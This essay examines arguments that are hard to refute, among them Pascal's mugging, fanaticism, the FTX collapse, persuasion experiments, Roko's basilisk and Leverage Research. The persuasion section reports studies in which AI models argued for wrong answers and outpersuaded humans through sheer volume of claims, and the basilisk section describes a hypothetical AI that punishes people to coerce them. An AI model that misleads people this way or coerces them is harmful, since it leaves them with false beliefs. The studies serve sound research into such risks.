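Scott Alexander could defer to archaeologists about the Bronze Age, but there was no consensus for him to adopt on Pascal's mugging, the simulation argument or the doomsday argument. He couldn't answer these arguments, yet even the smartest people he knew didn't live by them, and he called people's reluctance to do so commendable. The closest to an exception was a friend's story about a man who became a religious fundamentalist because of Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs any downside of believing in God.

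### Three arguments

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), Bostrom tells a version with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a magical reward the next day. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day of life and puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives Pascal an expected gain of 1,000/10 − 1 = 99 days. Pascal can find no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

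In his 2003 simulation argument, Bostrom assumed that a sufficiently advanced civilization could run computer simulations of people like its ancestors, with experiences like ours. He concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations die out before they reach that stage, almost none that reach it run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. If one civilization in a thousand gets there and runs a million simulations of a history like its own, simulated histories outnumber real ones by 1,000 to 1. Bostrom didn't claim to know which of the three is true.

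The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the doomsday argument, which Bostrom explains with numbered cubicles in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*. God tosses a coin. On heads he creates one person in each of a hundred cubicles, and on tails he fills only the first ten. You find yourself in cubicle 7. The chance of that was 1 in 10 on tails and 1 in 100 on heads, so you should be 91 percent sure of tails. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that humanity will die out within a century, after 200 billion people have lived. Otherwise, 200 trillion people will live. About 60 billion people came before you. Being born that early is 1,000 times more likely if only 200 billion people ever live, so the odds of early extinction rise from 5:95 to 5,000:95, a probability of about 98 percent.

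*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* cites several philosophers who make a well-known reply to this argument, that a person's own existence is also evidence about how many people will live. If 1,000 times as many people will live, she had 1,000 times as many chances to be one of them. This exactly cancels the shift and returns the odds to 5:95. But Bostrom thought this reasoning presumptuous, because it would let a philosopher tell physicists, without an experiment, that whichever theory predicts the most inhabitants is almost certainly true.

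Someone could accept the simulation and doomsday arguments without living very differently. A person in a simulation still has to eat and pay the rent. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives such radically skeptical possibilities a probability of about 1 percent in *1% Skepticism* (2015), and spends half the essay on how that should affect his conduct. Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument might make it more urgent to reduce threats to human survival, which many people favor anyway. So Alexander's observation is most informative about the mugging, where accepting the argument would mean handing over money at once, and people still refuse.

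### How tiny probabilities take over

In an expected-value calculation, an unlikely claim can outweigh everything else if its payoff grows faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky saw that Solomonoff induction, a standard way of assigning probabilities, allows this. It is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. It measures the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each additional bit halves the probability.

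A short program can describe a very large number. In the arrow notation Yudkowsky used, 3^3 is 27 and 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. One more arrow gives 3^^^3, a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. Suppose the mugger's threat starts with a probability of 1 in 10^20 and each additional arrow adds ten bits to the program, dividing the probability by about 1,000.

| Deaths threatened | Probability | Expected deaths |
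|---|---|---|
| 3^3, or 27 | 10^−20 | 2.7 × 10^−19 |
| 3^^3, or 7.6 trillion | 10^−23 | 7.6 × 10^−11 |
| 3^^^3 | 10^−26 | still practically 3^^^3 |

In the first two rows, the victim loses almost nothing by keeping her five dollars. The third threat is the least likely, but it outweighs everything else she cares about, because dividing a number that large by 10^26 makes hardly any difference. Yudkowsky would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he couldn't say which rule justified his refusal. He worried that an AI built to follow the calculation exactly would lack the instinct to refuse, and he asked readers for a solution.

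One reader replied that paying might be as likely to cause the deaths as prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel. Another answered that people do what they say more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky had already seen that the cancellation would have to be exact, since any difference gets multiplied by the same huge number. A third reader pointed out that if she pays once, others will demand money by threatening enough deaths. This is a good reason for a policy of never paying, but someone strictly calculating expected value would weigh the cost of the extra muggers against the threatened deaths and still pay.

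Robin Hanson suggested what Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a leverage penalty. If a vast number of people exist, very few of them can hold the fate of all the others, so the probability that you are one of those few should fall in proportion to the number at stake. A threat to a thousand times as many people is then a thousand times less likely, and the expected deaths stop growing with the size of the threat. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make someone dismiss a claim probable enough to act on. For example, with a penalty of 1 in 3^^^3, they would have to keep disbelieving the mugger even after watching him lift a mountain.

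A simpler approach is to ignore very small probabilities. The LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to justify a cutoff but concedes that it remains a little arbitrary. Which risks fall below a cutoff also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Someone who ignores anything less likely than one in a million could ignore a million separate ways of dying tomorrow, each with a chance of one in two million, even though her total chance of dying would be 50 percent.

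The post also objects that people now call any argument with low probability and high stakes a "Pascal's mugging". Whether the AI risk argument deserves the name depends first on how probable the risk is. But the puzzle can arise without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, and argues for it using only plausible facts about the long-term future and a minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

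### The case for fanaticism

Some philosophers think we should accept the result. Hayden Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, asks how someone should spend $2,000 on charity. Bednets would certainly prevent one death from malaria. Research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. He defines fanaticism as the view that any chance above zero of a large enough finite good is better than a modest good that is certain. On this view, the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

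Wilkinson admits this seems absurd to most people, but he distrusts their intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss. That is a reason to discount quick reactions, but it doesn't show that a considered refusal to act on a 1 in 10^100 chance is a mistake.

His better arguments don't assume that people should maximize expected value. One starts with a choice between saving one life for certain and a 99.9999 percent chance of saving 10 billion. Most people would take the gamble, and would then trade it for another that cuts the chance by the same proportion but could save vastly more lives. After about 21 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion. If every trade was an improvement, the last gamble is better than saving the one life for certain.

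Someone who refuses to follow him must also accept one of two odd results. Suppose she prefers saving a million lives for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number, however large. If she would take the gamble when the alternative is saving one life for certain, her preference depends on the scale, even though each life is worth as much as the last. If she would always choose the certain good, however small, then there must be two almost identical probabilities where a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as any benefit, however large, at the lower one.

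Beckstead and Thomas turn the same kind of chain into a choice among three unattractive theories. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers ten years with a probability of 0.999, then 100 years with 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. According to Beckstead and Thomas, every theory of how good such gambles are must have at least one of these properties:

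- **Recklessness.** Some finite payoff is large enough to make an arbitrarily tiny chance of it better than any given sure thing. This is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the payoff, however large, is worth a tiny decrease in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity.** B can be better than A, and C better than B, without C being better than A.

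Anyone who rejects timidity must accept each of the devil's trades, and if "better than" is transitive, she must also prefer the last ticket to the first. Tomi Francis gives everyday examples in a *Summary* of their paper. It is timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you might win tomorrow's lottery.

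A timid theory usually puts an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be, so the better choice can depend on distant events. Suppose the value of n good lives is n/(n + 1 billion), which never reaches 1. One billion lives for certain are then worth 0.5, and a 40 percent chance of a trillion lives is worth 0.4, so the certain option is better. But if we also count the 60 billion people who have already lived, the certain option raises the total value by 0.00026 and the gamble raises it by 0.0062 on average, more than 20 times as much. Someone who follows this theory would need to know how many people lived in ancient Egypt before she could decide, though nothing she does can affect them. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

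Beckstead and Thomas show that under a reckless theory any chance of an infinite payoff beats every finite certainty, which leads back to Pascal's original wager. They also find that anyone who handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, and gives recklessness any credence, must become reckless. They take non-transitivity less seriously and leave it largely to others. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), Jeffrey Russell found that the general principles behind some of these arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism itself, while restricted versions support it. He also found that all the remaining consistent views are very strange.

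Refusing the mugger and paying him therefore both have theoretical drawbacks. Moore's reply to the skeptic works here too. A person can be more confident that she should keep her wallet than that every one of 50,000 trades is an improvement, even if she doesn't know which trade to refuse.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the estimates people put into expected value calculations, rather than expected value itself, in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, published in August 2011. He wrote that when a rough calculation shows one charity doing a thousand times as much good as another, people should combine that figure with what they already believed about charities, and that the rougher the calculation, the less it should change their minds.

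Suppose that before making any estimate, a donor's beliefs about the value v of an action follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Her estimate X equals v plus an error with mean 0 and variance s². By Bayes' rule, the probability of a particular v after she sees X is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(X − v)²/(2s²))

The most probable value of v is the one that makes v²/2 + (X − v)²/(2s²) as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = (X − v)/s², and solving for v gives the adjusted value:

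v = X / (1 + s²)

The result is also a bell curve, so this is its mean as well as its peak. An estimate of 10 with s = 1 becomes 5. An estimate of 1,000 with s = 1,000 becomes 1,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001, so the donor should value the smaller, more reliable estimate about 5,000 times as much. If the error is always as large as the estimate, the adjusted value peaks at 0.5 when X is 1 and then falls toward zero as X grows, so a mugger who raises his promise without offering evidence makes his offer less attractive.

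The adjustment works only if the error, s, grows with the claimed value, X. If s stays at 1, the adjusted value is always half of X, so the mugger can again get his way by making X large enough. The adjustment therefore protects people only when they recognize how unreliable an extraordinary estimate is.

The choice of prior is easier to criticize. A bell curve with variance 1 gives any action a probability of about 1 in 10^23 of being worth more than 10, which practically rules out exceptional actions before anyone has looked for them. Yet eradicating smallpox did far more good than a typical health project. Suppose instead that the bell curve describes the base-10 logarithm of an action's value, so that a tenfold difference is one standard deviation. An estimate of 1,000 that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten then becomes 3, and the formula gives 3/(1 + 1) = 1.5. Converted back,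 the median estimate is 10^1.5, or about 32, which is much less than 1,000 but still far larger than any value that is plausible under the first prior.

Donors also have to choose a prior. A donor who compares a proposal with all charities will use a different prior from one who compares it with attempts to prevent disasters, and a prior with mean 0 assumes that the typical action achieves nothing. Karnofsky's formula is therefore better for showing that large, rough estimates should shrink than for calculating by how much.

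### Long chains and many weak reasons

Karnofsky made the point more broadly in a 2014 essay on "sequence thinking" and "cluster thinking". A sequence thinker builds one model of a decision, estimates each quantity in it and multiplies. If one number is vast, it determines the answer, even when she made it up. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from many angles, some of them informal, and limits the weight of each according to its reliability.

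In the $2,000 donation example, multiplying a tiny probability by infinitely many lives makes the positronium research win by any margin one likes. A cluster thinker would count that model as one consideration. She would also ask how often such speculative projects work, whether physicists think this one is promising, and whether she would learn from the result. Each of these considerations is weak, but if most favor bednets, she buys bednets. Karnofsky thought sequence thinking was valuable for finding ideas and cluster thinking was better for making decisions.

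Nobody has a formula for the limits, so a person who dislikes a conclusion can call its model unreliable and add familiar considerations until she gets the answer she wanted. Familiar considerations also tend to overlap, as books about Atlantis do, so together they may outweigh a new argument that refutes an assumption they share.

In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described the problem with an image that became popular, the "train to crazy town". A passenger boards because she wants to help others as much as she can. At later stops she concludes that she should care about people who will live millions of years from now, then about whether she is in a simulation, and perhaps about infinite universes. The same reasoning seems to lead from each stop to the next, and most people want to get off somewhere.

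Any particular stop can look arbitrary, just as each of the devil's trades is hard to refuse, but the stops are less alike than the image makes them seem. Caring about future people requires a moral judgment, while the doomsday argument requires a disputed view about how to reason from one's own existence. A passenger can have a good reason to doubt the second without doubting the first. If she can't find such a reason, she can still divide her efforts and money among several views instead of letting one view control them all.

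### The bet Sam Bankman-Fried defended

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent donor to effective altruist causes. Cowen described a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying the one we have, and asked whether he would keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried added caveats, including that the second Earth would have to add its full value, but he defended continuing to play. When Cowen suggested that he would almost certainly end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that he might also end up with something enormously valuable.

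Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02.

| Rounds | Expected value, as a multiple of the stake | Chance that anything is left | What the survivors have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 times the stake |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 7.2 | 6 × 10^−30 | 1.3 × 10^30 times |

Each bet raises the expected value but lowers the chance of survival, which falls toward zero, so a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually. Unlike the mugger's victim, she starts with a better-than-even bet, and her chance of survival becomes tiny only because she keeps repeating it.

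Ordinary gamblers avoid this by staking only part of their money. The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, maximizes the long-run rate of growth. In this game, it would have her stake 2 percent of her money each round, and in a typical run she would have about 7 times her starting money after 10,000 rounds. In a Twitter thread in December 2020, Bankman-Fried wrote that he would personally bet more than the Kelly rule allows, because an extra dollar was worth nearly as much to him when he was rich as when he was poor. That is reasonable for a donor whose gifts are small compared with the problem. He can't easily extend it to a bet on the whole Earth, because no other donor would be left if he lost.

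### Did this reasoning help cause the collapse of FTX?

FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their money and it couldn't pay them. Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried also owned, had spent billions of dollars of their deposits. Bankman-Fried pleaded not guilty and denied defrauding anyone, but in November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. In March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

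The most direct evidence that his philosophy mattered comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend. She testified that he would accept a coin flip that might destroy the world, as long as the other outcome made the world more than twice as good. She also said he rejected utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had a reason to help them. But the interview and the Twitter thread support her account of his attitude to risk, and he made those statements before anyone accused him of a crime. At sentencing, Kaplan treated the coin flip as a key to the case.

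There is less evidence that this attitude led him to take customers' money. Ellison testified that in June 2022, after cryptocurrency prices crashed and lenders wanted their loans back, he directed her to repay them with FTX customers' funds. Executives with no interest in philosophy have covered losses in the same way, and anyone who already faces ruin has little to lose from one more gamble. Shortly after the collapse, in messages to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, Bankman-Fried agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. He later said he had meant corporate image-making, but on either account his statements are poor evidence of his motives.

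The philosopher William MacAskill, who had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money to give it away, argued in 2024 that the fraud probably didn't come from a careful calculation. He cited research in which white-collar criminals rarely describe weighing costs against benefits. MacAskill had an obvious interest in defending effective altruism, but his point is sound as far as it goes. An honest calculation would also have counted the customers' losses and the damage to every cause Bankman-Fried supported.

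The record shows fairly well that Bankman-Fried was willing to risk ruin for a higher expected value, which may explain why his companies took on so much risk that a fall in prices could bankrupt them. It doesn't show that he calculated the expected value of stealing and found it positive. Nick Beckstead, who had helped set out the problems with reckless theories, ran FTX's main charitable fund until he and its staff resigned during the collapse, so Bankman-Fried employed someone who could have explained the objections to him.

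## How easily are people argued into false beliefs?

Whether people should practice epistemic learned helplessness depends on how often false arguments convince them, and Scott Alexander had little evidence on this beyond his own experience. Psychologists have since measured how often arguments persuade people, and some have measured this separately for true and false claims.

### Mercier's case that people are stubborn

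Hugo Mercier, one of the two cognitive scientists who questioned Henrich's account of manioc, thinks people resist new ideas by default, contrary to the common worry that they are gullible. In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, he argues that changing their minds takes long-standing trust, clear expertise and sound arguments.

Mercier thinks humans became warier of what they hear as they became open to more kinds of messages, and he compares this to diet. A koala eats only eucalyptus leaves, but rats and humans will try almost anything that looks edible, so they have to be much warier about food. Similarly, other primates mostly respond to a few fixed signals, while humans can take in messages about any subject. If Mercier is right, a person who can't think clearly should become more stubborn. Many people instead picture persuasion as an arms race in which liars improve their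 tricks and listeners improve their defenses, so a tired or distracted listener loses her defenses and believes whatever she hears.

He relies on three main pieces of evidence:

- During the Korean War, American prisoners endured torture and sleep deprivation, and many people feared that their captors had brainwashed them. Only 23 of about 4,400 chose to go to China, or half a percent. Mercier thinks probably none of them had really converted. They had cooperated with their captors and feared courts-martial at home.
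- In the 1950s, people feared that cinemas could sell Coca-Cola by flashing messages too fast to notice. Nobody had actually run such an advertisement, and later experiments found no meaningful effect on behavior.
- The psychologist Daniel Gilbert gave people statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "a ghoren is a jug", and told them a moment later whether each was true. If a task distracted them at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people believe first and doubt afterward. Mercier replies that his subjects knew nothing about ghorens. When people hear something that conflicts with what they know, such as "soft soap is edible", their first reaction is to reject it.

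The prisoners and the cinema audiences are weak evidence about arguments, because the prisoners were coerced and the audiences had words flashed at them. Alexander was worried about a patient talker whose points all fit together. He agrees with Mercier that most people don't change their minds, since the uneducated listener in his example ends by insisting that she knows he is wrong. But Mercier thinks people are wary to begin with, while Alexander thinks they learn to be wary from bad arguments.

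People who are hard to persuade can also be bad at telling true arguments from false ones. If a false argument convinces 2 listeners in 100 and a true one convinces 4, hardly anyone is fooled, but listeners are only twice as likely to be convinced when the argument is true (a likelihood ratio of 2). To measure this ratio, researchers have to test both true and false arguments on similar people.

### How far an AI can move people

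Experiments with AI come closest to Alexander's picture, because a chatbot can argue fluently with thousands of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with someone arguing for it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell people whether they were talking to a human or one of several recent AI models. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

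The AI moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did. Its human rivals did less well.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Forty-three of the debaters came back for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could easily be chance.

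The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying, as the debaters did. Normally it wrote almost 300 words at once and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Groups that made more claims persuaded more, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also very bad at spotting inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect relationship).

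A shift of 13 points doesn't show that people can be talked into anything, and most of it faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked some of the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Mercier would expect this fading, but the AI also persuaded people to act. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more.

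### Does being persuaded say anything about the truth?

These results can't supply a likelihood ratio because policy positions aren't simply true or false, but results from quiz questions can. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer ten two-choice questions correctly. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either a human paid for successful persuasion or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

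People working alone answered 70.2 percent of the questions correctly. They got 82.4 percent right when Claude argued for the correct answer and 55.1 percent when it argued for a wrong one. Claude's true arguments therefore corrected about 41 percent of the answers that would have been wrong, and its false arguments turned about 22 percent of the answers that would have been right into wrong ones. The likelihood ratio between these two rates is 1.9.

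Being persuaded was therefore some evidence for the new answer, but people's first answers were usually right, and the ratio was too small to outweigh that. Of the answers Claude changed, only 12.2 / (12.2 + 15.1), or about 45 percent, changed for the better, so people would have done slightly better to ignore Claude. The human persuaders helped and harmed equally, by 7.8 percentage points. These are net figures, because the researchers compared groups and didn't record what each person thought before the conversation.

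Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, recorded whether participants changed their minds. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the last conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant's answer, so anyone who ended up agreeing with the advisor had changed their mind.

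| Experiment | Convinced by a true claim | Convinced by a false claim | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (estimated) | 41% | 22% | 1.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, paid humans (estimated) | 26% | 11% | 2.4 |
| Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5, questions people were least sure of | 76% | 82% | 0.9 |
| Jones and colleagues, GPT-5, questions people felt sure of | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |
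| Jones and colleagues, human advisors, questions people felt sure of | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |

The third row very nearly meets the condition that Alexander's refusal requires. The difference between 76 and 82 percent could easily be chance, so the ratio is about 1. People who knew little about a question therefore learned nothing from the fact that an AI had convinced them. Those who felt sure of their answers did better, presumably because they knew something that could expose a bad argument. Carl Sagan and the professor of Semitics differed over Velikovsky for the same reason.

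The last two rows suggest that being convinced by a person is better evidence that a claim is true than being convinced by an AI. This is plausible, since a person may struggle to invent reasons for a false answer. But the difference between the two ratios was not statistically significant, and the AI's advantage for true claims was only marginally significant.

The experimenters chose at random which side the persuader took, so all these ratios leave out what a listener would normally know about the persuader's reliability. Suppose a woman uses an AI that is right 19 times in 20 when it disagrees with her. With GPT-5's figures from the table, the probability that it is right rises to 96 percent if its argument convinces her and falls to 92 percent if it doesn't. So nearly all her reason to believe it comes from its record, not from finding its argument convincing. If someone has instructed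 the same AI to sell her something, she can no longer rely on that record and has only the ratio of 1.2 to go on.

### Do people learn from being fooled?

The experiments by Jones and colleagues also test Alexander's view that bad arguments teach people caution, because each advisor built up a record of being right or wrong over the first four conversations. In their third experiment, the fifth question was the one a participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

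Participants who saw the correct answer after every conversation adjusted their trust in the AI to its record. An AI that had been wrong four times talked 21 percent of them out of their correct answer, compared with 67 percent for one that had been right four times. Among participants who never saw the correct answers, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded 48 percent and the one that had always been right persuaded 38 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

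People can therefore learn caution from bad arguments, but only if they find out that the arguments were bad. The 67 percent figure is also a reason to be wary of good records, since a swindler can build one by promptly repaying the first small investment.

The results fit poorly with Mercier's view that trust takes a long time to earn. Participants' trust in the AI was high from the first conversation, and they mostly lost it when they saw mistakes. The AI's arguments also mattered. In the third experiment, it changed 42 percent of minds when it could argue, compared with 17 percent when it gave only its answer. But participants lost nothing by giving in on a quiz. Mercier's claim is more plausible for beliefs that would make someone lose her savings or her friends, which no experimenter can ethically test.

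### Are open-minded people more gullible?

If Alexander is right, people who are more willing to change their minds should pick up more false beliefs. Psychologists call roughly that willingness actively open-minded thinking, which means looking for evidence against one's own beliefs, tolerating uncertainty and revising one's conclusions. They measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "People should revise their conclusions in response to relevant new information". Agreeing that changing one's mind is a sign of weakness lowers the score.

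Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, gave an eight-item version to 1,692 people across three studies. High scorers were less likely to believe in conspiracies, extrasensory perception and God, and more likely to accept that humans are warming the climate. The score predicted beliefs better among Democrats than among Republicans.

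In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, Stanovich and Toplak used a 13-item version in a survey of American adults. They included some conspiracies that really happened, to see whether open-minded people were more accurate or just more skeptical.

| What people believed or supported | Correlation with open-minded thinking |
|---|---|
| Paranormal claims | −0.38 |
| False conspiracy theories | −0.38 |
| Real conspiracies | 0.04 (no clear relationship) |
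| Anti-democratic attitudes | −0.15 |
| Political violence | −0.20 |

General suspicion didn't work as well for telling real conspiracies from false ones. People who saw hidden forces behind events were more likely to believe in real conspiracies, but even more likely to believe in false ones. People who trusted the government were less likely to believe in either kind. People who thought more open-mindedly were more likely to reject false conspiracies, but no more likely to reject real ones.

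These correlations are modest. If both scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.38 would mean that 38 percent of people with above-average open-mindedness had above-average belief in the paranormal, compared with 62 percent of everyone else. For political violence, the figures would be 44 and 56 percent.

*Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a journal paper by the same two researchers, Stanovich and Toplak. The paper appears to use the same survey of 682 people, so it adds little independent evidence. The word "protects" in the headline goes too far, because a correlation can't show whether open-mindedness keeps people away from extremism, whether extremists come to despise changing one's mind, or whether something else, such as intelligence, affects both. Stanovich and Toplak planned to look at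 intelligence next. The questionnaire also records what people think they should do with evidence, which may differ from what they do. Pennycook and colleagues cite research in which people who scored high on open-mindedness were more divided along party lines about scientific issues such as global warming.

Even so, the results count against a broad version of Alexander's fear. People score lower on the questionnaire if they agree that considering too many different opinions leads to muddled thinking. Alexander might well have agreed after reading four incompatible theories of the Flood. People who agree with such statements generally hold more false beliefs. But the questionnaire has no item on whether to accept every argument one can't refute, and someone can value contrary evidence without doing that.

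### Engineers among violent Islamists

The social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog collected records of 404 men in violent Islamist groups and, unlike Phil Goetz in his count of terrorists, had a comparison group. Nearly 20 percent of the men were engineers, versus about 3.5 percent of the working-age population in their countries. Among the men known to have gone beyond high school, 44 percent had trained in engineering, compared with about 18 percent of graduates in their home countries.

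The 20 percent figure is more than five times what one would expect, even though it counts every man of unknown education as a non-engineer, so gaps in the records don't explain the excess. But it is very weak evidence about any particular engineer, because only a tiny fraction of engineers ever join such groups.

Alexander's guess that clever people have never been harmed by bad arguments could apply to engineers, who are generally good at exams and used to trusting a chain of reasoning. Gambetta and Hertog favored a different explanation. They thought engineering attracts more people who like order and definite answers, and that many engineers in Islamic countries couldn't find work that matched their training. They considered this combination more likely than chance effects of friendship networks or a demand for men who could build bombs.

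Their best evidence against Alexander's guess is that engineers were almost absent from violent left-wing groups. Marxists had plenty of elaborate arguments, so if engineers joined extremists because they couldn't resist a good argument, more of them should have joined the Marxists. Another reason for doubt is Mercier's view that people who want to attack a minority usually look for a justification afterward, so an extremist's theory may explain less of his conduct than he claims.

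## What harm has come from acting on strange conclusions?

Gambetta and Hertog compared violent Islamists with other graduates from the same countries, but nobody has made such a comparison for the rationalists. Most of the evidence that strange ideas harmed rationalists comes from members' writing about themselves and each other. Apart from the collapse of FTX and the killings linked to the Zizians, a small breakaway group, the harm they describe is mostly psychological.

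### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a well-meaning AI of the future might punish people who are alive today. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone will eventually build a superintelligent AI that wants to do as much good as it can. About 150,000 people die every day, so it would prefer that people had built it sooner.
2. People who think hard about such an AI can partly predict what it will do. If they expect it to punish everyone who knew about it and didn't give all they could to the cause, some of them will give more.
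3. The AI therefore has a reason to carry out the punishment, although it can't send a threat back in time.

The last two steps borrow from timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as if its choice also determined what others predict it will do. If he is right, two parties who can never communicate might still make a bargain by predicting each other, which rationalists call acausal trade. A threat can't influence anyone who has never thought of it, so the AI would gain nothing by punishing people who hadn't heard the argument. Reading the post therefore seemed dangerous, and people named the argument after the basilisk, a mythical reptile whose gaze kills.

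Roko wrote that the idea had already given one person at the Singularity Institute terrible nightmares. Later reports of breakdowns among readers are mostly secondhand, and nobody has counted the people affected. Taking ideas seriously could easily make the fear worse. Someone who thinks she must either refute an argument or accept it will keep thinking about this one, and thinking about the AI in detail supposedly exposes her to the threat.

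Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. The ban drew far more attention to the argument and convinced many outsiders that Yudkowsky believed it. In 2014 he said he never had. He had been shocked that Roko would publicly post an idea that Roko himself thought would get its readers tortured. He also worried that some other version of the argument might work, and saw no way that knowing about it could benefit anyone.

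Few academic decision theorists have discussed the argument in print, but their theories give good reasons to reject it. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it brings about. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't make them build it sooner, so the AI has no reason to do it. Under timeless decision theory, the AI might still have a reason to keep to a threat that had worked, but the person it threatens then has a reason never to give in, because the AI gains nothing by threatening someone who would ignore it. The bargain also requires her to predict a superintelligence accurately, which no human can do. And she can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people who gave in. As with Pascal's mugger, these two possibilities may not cancel exactly, so a firm policy of ignoring such threats is the better defense.

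### Leverage Research

At Leverage Research, a nonprofit that a philosopher founded in 2011, members lived with strange ideas for years and experimented on themselves. They planned to improve the world by first learning how to change human minds. *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (Laurenson, 2026) describes members living and working together in a four-story building in Oakland, California. They spent hours "charting", drawing diagrams of the beliefs behind a habit and then trying to change those beliefs. In 2017 they added bodywork, a form of therapeutic touch.

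In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former researcher at Leverage, published an essay about her time there. She and some colleagues had come to fear that other people could plant harmful things in their minds, which some of them called demons. She prayed for hours most nights for months to get rid of hers, and wrote of "near constant terror at being mentally invaded". She also reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress. A supervisor had told her in private that Leverage's founder was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived, better than Kant.

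Many of these people had scientific training and had been skeptical of anything mystical. Laurenson reports an argument that helped change their minds. The founder asked a cognitive scientist to imagine taking a pill and floating off the ground for five minutes, then taking another with the same result. He then asked whether the scientist would need a controlled trial to believe the pill worked. The scientist and other members came to think that researchers looking for very large effects don't need control groups.

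That is reasonable for levitation, which everyone in the room can see, but much less so for a feeling that someone has put something in your mind, which expectation alone might produce. One member asked colleagues who thought they could read people from several feet away to tell him, through a wall, whether anyone was on the other side. They brought him examples they thought proved their skill, but he could always think of an ordinary way they might have got the information.

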